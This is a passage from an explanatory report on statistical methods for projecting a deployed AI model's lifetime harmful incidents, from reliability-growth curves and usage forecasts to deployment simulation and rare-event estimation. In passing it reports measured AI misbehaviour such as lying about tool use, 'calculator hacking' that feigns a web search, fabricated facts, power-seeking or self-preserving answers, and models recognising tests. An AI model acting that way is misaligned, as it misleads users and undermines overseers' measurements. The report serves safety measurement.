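These projections range from 11 to 160, and there is not enough incident data to tell which is right. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each parameter, and lower is better. The four fitted models score within one point of each other, and the constant-rate model has the lowest score.

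An analyst therefore has to choose the curve based on what causes the incidents. A curve that levels off at a finite total might suit a program with a fixed list of bugs, but it is hard to justify for a language model, because users can always ask something new and the model's answers to the same question vary. The assumption of perfect repair is doubtful even for ordinary software, because fixing one defect can introduce another, as *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) notes.

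### Driverless cars in California

Driverless test cars provide one of the few long records of AI failures with known exposure. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) covers 482 cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. Over about 4.3 million miles, these cars had 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode). Most were not accidents, so the results describe the software's reliability more than the harm it did.

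The researchers fitted several growth models to the rate per thousand miles. Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 over the two years, and Cruise's fell from about 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from about 10 to 0.1, but its early events all came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6.

The standard formula with the lowest AIC varied by company. It was the Gompertz model for Waymo and Cruise, a Weibull-based curve with a ceiling for Pony AI, and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox, where it reduced to a constant rate. Flexible splines had a lower AIC than any formula for three of the four companies, by about 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI. Splines are useful for checking whether a simple curve misses part of the pattern, but they don't assume an overall trend that can be extended past the last observation.

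Even with 224 events, Waymo's data did not show whether the total would be finite, because the Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto models fit almost equally well (AIC scores of 2,769.70 and 2,769.78). Under the fitted Gompertz curve, a car driving 1,000 miles every day would have about 60 disengagements in the first two years and only about 26 more however long it kept driving, whereas under Musa-Okumoto the total would grow without limit.

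The September 2026 reanalysis by Pan and colleagues, which found no clear improvement at Waymo, used monthly totals from the same records. The slopes in the table below are monthly changes in the logarithm of the rate per mile. To check for overdispersion, the researchers calculated φ, which compares the scatter of the monthly counts around the line with the scatter a Poisson process would produce. It should be close to 1. If φ is larger, multiplying the standard error of the slope by √φ allows for the extra variation.

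| Company | Disengagements | Dispersion φ | Monthly slope | Adjusted standard error | 95% range for monthly change in rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | −4% to +5% |

Before the adjustment, Waymo's slope had a standard error of 0.011 and was 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline evidence of improvement. After the adjustment, it was only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Extending the adjusted range another two years would put Waymo's rate anywhere between about 28% and 128% of its starting level. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's record justified further monitoring but no claim of progress.

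The adjustment does not explain why Waymo's counts varied so much. Hong and colleagues had found no sign that some cars were more prone to failure than others, once they allowed for mileage. Pan and colleagues suggest that events may have clustered in certain months, or that the fleet or the mix of routes may have changed. They also used monthly totals, which leave out detail about individual cars that the earlier study used.

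The assistant has too few incidents to measure φ, but clustering would widen the projection. If its eight incidents were four pairs, each with a single cause, there would be only four independent events. As a rough guide, the interval for β would then run from 0.19 to 1.56, and the projected total would lie between about 14 and 860.

### The missing application to language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a growth model to the harms of a deployed language model. The closest work concerns other failures. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* considers growth models for forecasting when machine-learning services will go offline. The operator's monitoring can detect an outage, which makes outages easier to count than harmful answers.

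Pan and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Faddi and colleagues (2025), who repeatedly attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and retrained it. They fitted growth models to the number of misclassified images, with the type and strength of attack as additional variables. These variables helped the models track the discovery of errors. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell during retraining before it recovered, so a round of fixes does not necessarily make an AI system safer.

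The main obstacle is a lack of suitable records. Pan and colleagues say the same models could be applied to AI agents, but they know of no long-running field record that pairs agents' failures with exposure and details of the system. To produce one, a developer would need to log exposure and the versions of the model, its tools and its policies with each incident. Developers may already have such logs privately.

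### Whether to project with growth models at all

The National Research Council's panel reviewed growth models for the US Department of Defense and objected to using them for forecasts, partly because reliability under the power law improves continuously, even while engineers run tests without changing anything. The panel also found that time spent on testing often predicts reliability poorly, because reliability depends on what the tests involve. A machine repaired after a test in the cold may still fail more often in a later test in the heat.

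The panel accepted growth models for planning how much testing a new system needs, and for tracking its reliability during development if analysts check the assumptions. It did not support using them to predict future reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show that the models cannot predict "past the very near future".

Practitioners can reasonably defend growth models. The Department of Defense's handbook argues that these models use every recorded failure, provide confidence limits and let analysts test the fit, which leaves less room for opinion or bias. NIST calls the power law very successful for data from industrial improvement programmes. The methods can also be used after a product reaches customers, for example to estimate the number of failures expected during a warranty period, as Crow describes in *Practical Methods for Analyzing the Reliability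 of Repairable Systems*.

Much of this success is in tracking failures or projecting them a short way ahead, whereas a lifetime harm projection extends the curve much further. In one of ReliaSoft's examples, six systems had 82 failures in 2,909 hours of testing, and the model projects about two more by 3,000 hours, which extends the record by 3%. Projecting the assistant's record from 100 million to 2 billion conversations extends it by 1,900%.

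The panel suggests choosing β for test planning by looking at the reliability growth of similar systems. NIST's typical values for industrial improvement tests correspond to a β of 0.4 to 0.7, which would give the assistant between 27 and 65 lifetime incidents. But those values come from programmes designed to find and remove faults, and no comparable collection exists for language models. Using them would assume that the assistant is improving, which its own incident record does not establish.

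A growth curve is more useful to the assistant's developer over a shorter period. For the next 100 million conversations, the Crow-AMSAA fit projects about five incidents, with a range of about 2 to 11 based on the interval for β, while a constant rate projects eight. The developer would learn the actual count long before the assistant's retirement and could then refit the curve with twice as much exposure.

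## Allowing for growth and change in how the model is used

In growth models, the incident rate changes because the assistant changes, but the way people use it can change too. They may have more conversations than the developer forecast, ask for different things, or lose access to the model earlier or later than planned. More conversations and a longer lifetime both add exposure, so future incidents rise in proportion. At the assistant's average rate of 0.08 incidents per million conversations, a lifetime of 1 billion conversations would leave 72 incidents to come, and a lifetime of 4 billion would leave 312. If people ask for different things, the average rate changes too.

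### How far use will grow

New products often follow an S-shaped adoption curve, in which use grows quickly at first and then levels off. A common formula is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) e^(−gt))

N₀ is the starting level of use, g is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While use is far below the ceiling, the curve is almost the same as N₀e^(gt), which doesn't contain K. Early data can therefore fit many different ceilings.

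Suppose a service starts with 100,000 conversations a day and would double every month if nothing limited its growth. After three months, it would have 702,000 conversations a day if its ceiling were 5 million and 789,000 if its ceiling were 50 million. A small error in the growth rate could hide that difference. After a year, it would have 4.9 million conversations a day with the lower ceiling and 44.6 million with the higher one.

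ChatGPT's growth shows how large the error can be. The figures below come from OpenAI's statements, as reported by Willison (2024), Mezha's *Sam Altman said ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly active users* (2025) and CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The latest figure comes directly from OpenAI's *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) and covers all the company's products.

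| Date | Weekly active users |
|---|---:|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | More than 1 billion |

The number of users grew 2.5-fold between August 2024 and March 2025. An analyst who extended that growth to the end of July 2026 would have predicted about 4.1 billion users, roughly four times the actual number. OpenAI had far better data and still missed its target. It had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

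A forecast of the number of users also leaves out how much each person does with the model. OpenAI followed a sample of people who opened ChatGPT accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

These figures describe a product, which runs on a succession of models. A model's use usually climbs after its release and drops when a successor replaces it as the default. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in 2025, while the number of people using ChatGPT kept growing. An analyst who applied ChatGPT's growth to GPT-4o would have greatly overestimated the model's future exposure.

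### How long the model will stay in service

Developers publish when they withdraw models. The Claude retirement dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the release dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks software support. OpenAI lists its planned shutdowns, and its model names contain the version dates.

| Model | Released | Retired | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---:|
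| Claude 2.0 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 |
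| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |

The newer Claude models lasted about half as long as the older ones. *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* reports that Anthropic has usually announced a model's retirement about a year after release, which is consistent with these shorter lifetimes. But a list of retired models makes recent lifetimes look too short because it leaves out the models still in service. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out in October 2025 and still had no retirement date in November 2026.

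The assistant's planned 2 billion conversations look less certain given these dates. Suppose, as before, that it took 90 days to reach 100 million conversations and was then handling about 2.2 million a day. If daily use stayed at that level and the developer retired the assistant 14 months after launch, it would have about 750 million more conversations and 60 more incidents. If daily use instead kept rising by the same amount each day, it would have about 2.1 billion more conversations and 171 more incidents by then.

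A model may stay in use after its retirement date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, and Anthropic hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it can retire one sooner for safety reasons, so a serious incident could shorten a model's lifetime.

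Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so its use has no end date. An analyst can still project a total by assuming that use declines. If people use the model U times next year and use then falls by a fraction q every year, total future use is U/q. That total is twice next year's use if the fall is 50% a year, and ten times next year's use if it is 10%. Since nobody knows q when a model is new, it is safer to project harm over a fixed period, such as three years, and to state that period with the result.

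### A separate rate for each kind of use

Software engineers describe the usage mix with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input during actual use. The same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another if they ask it to do different things. If w is the share of exposure from each kind of use k, the average incident rate is

r = Σₖ wₖrₖ

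To account for a change in the mix of uses, the analyst estimates the rate of harm for each type of use from past incidents, then weights these rates by each type's expected share of future use instead of its past share.

Suppose four of the assistant's eight incidents came from 90 million chats and the other four from 10 million agent tasks. The rates are 0.044 per million chats and 0.4 per million agent tasks. If agent tasks remain 10% of use, each kind of use will produce 76 of the 152 future incidents. If they become 40% of the remaining 1,900 million conversations, the expected number is

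1,140 × 0.0444 + 760 × 0.4 ≈ 51 + 304 = 355

The projection more than doubles although the assistant itself hasn't changed. Every further ten percentage points of agent tasks would add about 68 incidents.

Eight incidents are enough to show that agent tasks are riskier here, but not how much riskier. If both kinds of use had the same incident rate, the chance that at least four of the eight incidents would come from agent tasks, which make up a tenth of the exposure, would be only 0.5%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.7 to 48.

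Splitting the record also makes the projection less precise, because each rate now rests on four events. The exact 95% limits for a count of four give a range of 83 to 778 around the estimate of 304 incidents from agent tasks. With the chats included, the range for the total is roughly 130 to 840, compared with 66 to 300 for the single rate based on all eight incidents. The narrower range assumes that the future mix of uses matches the past one, so it would be misleading if the mix changed. Splitting further soon stops being useful. With eight kinds of use and one incident in each, the upper limit for each rate would be 220 times the lower limit.

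A shifting mix of uses can also distort a growth curve. If agent tasks rose from 5% to 15% of use during the observation period, the average incident rate would rise by 57%. A Crow-AMSAA fit to all the incidents would make the assistant appear to be getting worse.

### Sharing evidence between kinds of use

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one rate for everything and a separate rate for each use. It assumes that related uses have similar rates, so the estimate for a use with little data relies partly on data from the others. For the assistant, the analyst could start each rate with a prior equivalent to one incident in 12.5 million conversations, which matches the overall average. The estimated rate for agent tasks would fall from 0.4 to 0.22 per million, and the projection would fall from 355 to about 225. The size of these drops depends on how strongly the analyst pools the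 rates, and two kinds of use provide almost no evidence about how strong the pooling should be.

HIP-LLM, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published in November 2025, shares evidence in this way, then weights the results by usage and reports a range of answers. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. The success rates of subdomains within a domain come from a shared distribution, while the domains are independent of one another.

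The researchers tested HIP-LLM on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using tasks from two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no real usage data, so they set the weights by the size of each benchmark.

They then changed the mix of the two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, but only 55% on RACE-H, a set of school comprehension tests. Raising the share of RACE-H from 10% to 90% would cut its weighted score from 87% to 59%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change would reduce its score only from 89% to 85%. The usage mix therefore matters most for a model with uneven performance, such as the assistant, whose agent tasks are nine times as risky as its chats.

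The evidence for the method's accuracy is weaker. In a simulation with 1,900 tasks and a known success rate of 58.6%, HIP-LLM's error was between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points with weights based on benchmark size, and between 0.4 and 1.2 with the true weights. With ten times as much data, the true weights made the error larger. Two of the median ranges reported for that larger simulation also lie entirely outside their 90% intervals, which suggests a mistake in the calculations or the table. The paper's text ranks Haiku 3.5 last on RACE-H, but its table gives Haiku the highest score.

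Failures also occurred in 9% to 58% of tasks in these tests, far more often than one harmful incident in 12.5 million conversations. The method also excludes agents with memory, which may account for much of the risk. The useful part of the method for a lifetime projection is its structure, especially its explicit weights and partial sharing of evidence.

### How much use has shifted

Large studies show that the usage mix can change considerably within a year. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of consumer conversations. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) gives their totals:

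| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work messages a day | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4-fold |
| Other messages a day | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0-fold |
| Share not about work | 53% | 73% | |

If a harm arose only in non-work conversations, and at a constant rate within them, its overall rate per message would have risen by 38% over the year. The shift toward non-work use came from existing users changing what they did as well as from new users joining. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, notes that people who joined later sent a larger share of non-work messages, but that the differences between groups were fairly small.

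The move to agents has been faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Growth was fastest among people who were not software developers. Fewer than 1% of people with individual accounts used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens from those accounts, so the shift is much larger when exposure is measured in tokens rather than users.

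The tasks also got longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 2026 the share was 25.6%. A language model estimated these durations from a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The measure counts anyone who made at least one such request in a month, so it would also rise if people made more requests. Even so, a tenfold increase in five months is hard to explain without a change in what people delegate.

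The change can be abrupt within a single organisation. Codex's share of output tokens in OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% in early April 2026 to 75% within a month. OpenAI encouraged its staff to use Codex and didn't limit their use, so other companies will probably move more slowly. But it is not extreme to assume that agent tasks will rise from 10% to 40% of the assistant's use.

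A short record can also fall in an unusual season. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. If an assistant were released in March, its early record would contain far too many tax questions to project harm for the whole year. The report also found that the share of personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

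### Early users and growing trust

A model's early users may differ from its later ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male and that use later grew faster in lower-income countries. OpenAI reported that by June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English. If a model made more harmful mistakes in Burmese than in English, an incident record drawn mostly from English speakers would barely show it.

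Later users also bring different tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's chat service fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026. An analyst can reweight by type of user just as by type of task, but each added category leaves fewer incidents for estimating the rate in each one.

Later users could face more or less danger than early ones. Software developers who adopt an agent early may recognise a destructive command before it runs, but they may also give the agent access to more valuable systems than a beginner would.

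The same person may also check the model's work less as trust grows. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes people using AI "more deeply" as they gain confidence. The incident rate depends on how often the model makes a harmful mistake and how often somebody catches it in time. If users caught 90% of such mistakes at first and 80% later, the number of incidents would double even though the model made no more mistakes.

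Some usage data fit this concern. When Anthropic compared conversations in which people produced blog posts or articles, the median one had 13 rounds of exchange in its chat and Cowork products, but only one human instruction in Claude Code, its coding agent. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week, which leaves less attention for each agent.

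Experience might also reduce harm. The Decoder reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they use it, perhaps because they learn what to ask and what to check. None of these findings measures harm, so they don't show which effect is larger. An analyst could compare the incident rates of new and long-standing users in the assistant's logs, but with eight incidents they could detect only a very large difference.

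### Uses that do not exist yet

Reweighting requires a past rate for every future use. If the developer later lets the assistant make payments, the record contains no rate for them, and even the rule of three can't give an upper limit without past exposure.

Suppose payments become 5% of the remaining conversations, or 95 million. They would cause about 4 incidents at the rate for chats and 38 at the rate for agent tasks. If they were ten times as risky as current agent tasks, they would cause 380, more than everything else in the projection.

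A hierarchical model could assume that the new use's rate comes from the same distribution as the rates seen so far. With only two known rates, estimating that distribution is mostly guesswork, and the rate for a use that gives the assistant new powers may fall outside it. An analyst can instead report the projection for existing uses and show separately how much a new use would add at several assumed rates.

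The developer could also limit the new use at first. If the first 10 million payments passed without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate would be 0.3 per million payments by the rule of three, or about 26 incidents in the remaining 85 million.

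## Using tests of the model to estimate failures not yet seen

Besides studying incidents, a developer can learn how often a model fails by running it again. The developer can start a copy from exactly the same conversation as often as it likes. If the copy only writes text for the developer to read, its failures harm nobody, but tests of agents with internet access have harmed outsiders, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

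A language model's answers to the same prompt can differ from run to run because the model chooses each word partly at random. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration so that weaknesses appear sooner. The adapted method gives a model the same prompts many times, often with settings that make its answers more random, and treats each answer as an independent trial. If two of 1,000 answers to a prompt are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.2%. A benchmark that samples three answers to that prompt would miss the failure 99.4% of the time.

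### Replaying real conversations

Repeated testing gives a failure rate for the test prompts, which may be very different from what users ask. Deployment simulation avoids this mismatch by replaying real past conversations through a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

The researchers start with a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, delete the rest, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The researchers then finalise the instructions for a grading model, which checks each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast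 of its rate in real use. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine covered deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing search results. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

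The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved their method and replaced the forecasts in April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the actual rates.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

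### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates.

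The researchers had registered a formal comparison with that simpler method, and the simulation did no better overall (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but made some large errors. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected a transcription error in the previous model's rate of fabricated facts. That error had made the simpler method look worse.

The table below gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

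| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed substantially. It beat the previous model's rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

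Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with an older OpenAI test made up of difficult prompts that had previously made models misbehave. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 larger changes to which both methods applied (92%), and the older test predicted seven (54%). Three of the older test's six errors concerned extremism, where it had found no unsafe answers from any model and so could not predict a change. When small changes are included, the gap narrows, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 changes and the older test on 16.

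The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a projection of 152 further incidents were too low by the same factor, the actual number would be more than 3,000.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the actual rates, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay itself, for example because tools respond differently. The replay caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

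OpenAI has since made the method part of its routine testing. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 for the same check on GPT-5.5. But the company had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. The newer simulation's forecasting accuracy is therefore less certain than the 1.2 suggests.

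Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI staff, another language model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitating model had the original files, past tool responses and other aids, a model used to pick out the simulated version was right only about half the time.

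Outsiders without access to the developer's logs, such as insurers, can use public conversations instead. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is a useful starting point, although the study tested it only on OpenAI's models and on ordinary chat.

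### Changes during a single deployment

The study is also relevant to the assumption that the rate is constant. Williams and colleagues checked how much rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The median change within one deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next.

The order reversed above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes came with a new model. Some of the variation within deployments is probably due to chance. The sample for GPT-5.1 had about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only two or three times a week. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so the results don't show how much of the change came from users.

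A lifetime projection depends more on the size of the change than on its cause. The assistant's first 100 million conversations may not predict the next 1,900 million well, even if its developer never replaces the underlying model. The developer could rerun the simulation each month with recent conversations, which would also capture changes in the usage mix. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations for forecasts too, rather than a sample from a longer period.

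### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but it would occur about 190 times in the assistant's remaining 1.9 billion conversations. If a million replays showed no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of three failures per million conversations, or 5,700 in the remaining conversations.

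Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes even more data. The GPT-5.4 study assumed that its audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, 700,000 conversations were enough to detect a new kind that occurred at least once in 35,000 conversations, allowing for chance and for as many as ten new kinds. The audit of GPT-5.4 found none. The researchers also ran the audit on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release, though that behaviour was relatively common.

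### Elicitation probability

A test that records only whether an answer was harmful doesn't show how likely a harmful answer was. Two queries may both produce harmless answers in a test, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. A developer can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the query. For one exact harmful sentence, the developer can calculate it from the probability the model assigns to each word.

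Small elicitation probabilities are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around their safety training. They first made each model choose its most likely next word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on the single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
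|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the expected number of harmful outputs is the sum of all the pᵢ. The chance of at least one, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the expected number of failures is one and the chance of at least one is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. In other cases, a few queries account for most of the risk, so the researchers also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability of any query in a deployment.

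### Extending the line to rarer queries

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the highest values become rarer in a regular way, so an analyst can extend the pattern beyond the largest value observed. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

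ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed.

Suppose a developer measures 999 queries. The method treats the highest score as the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest as the level that one in 100 exceeds. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, a score of −2.220, and the tenth highest is 1 in a million, a score of −2.626. If the eight scores in between lie on the same line,

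a = (ln 0.001 − ln 0.01) / (−2.220 + 2.626) ≈ −5.68

and b is about −19.52. For 100,000 queries, the forecast score is

Q = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) ≈ −1.41

Converting back gives p = e^(−e^1.41), or about 1 in 60. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by 1.5:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 13.82 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
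| 1,000 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1 in 60 |

The developer would have seen no harmful answers in an ordinary test of 999 queries, but could expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce one fairly often. The forecast is sensitive to the test results. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 30,000 and the scores still lay on a line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 311.

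The line also gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. In this example, about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the harmful output at least half the time, so we would expect fewer than one such query in the assistant's remaining 1.9 billion conversations, assuming one query per conversation. But this estimate extends the line more than a millionfold beyond the test, much further than anyone has checked.

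### How well the extrapolation worked

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how likely a model was to give instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers measured the risk for 100 to 1,000 of these and used the results to forecast the risk for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly used the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer.

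Across four models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

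In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. They also forecast how often various system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts had smaller errors, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent with real tools.

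The largest deployments in these experiments had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real users may ask different things later and attackers may adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would replace some of the assumptions about future queries with data. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk.

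### Making rare outputs common

One way to estimate rare failures is to forecast them from less dangerous queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with estimating a rare output's probability directly. Importance sampling estimates it directly by making the output more common in the test and then correcting for that change.

The developer first makes an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. It samples answers from this version and gives each harmful one a weight, equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. With k sampled answers,

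Estimated probability = (sum of the weights of the harmful answers) / k

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 attempts. The developer samples 500 answers from the altered version, and 50 are harmful. If each of the 50 was 1,000 times less likely to come from the real model than from the altered version, the estimated rate for the real model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the real model would have produced no harmful answers 95% of the time.

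In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can make the estimate unreliable. The altered model therefore has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer that the real model would. Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adjusting the real model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They keep it similar to the real model, for example by letting the real model finish answers that the altered one has started.

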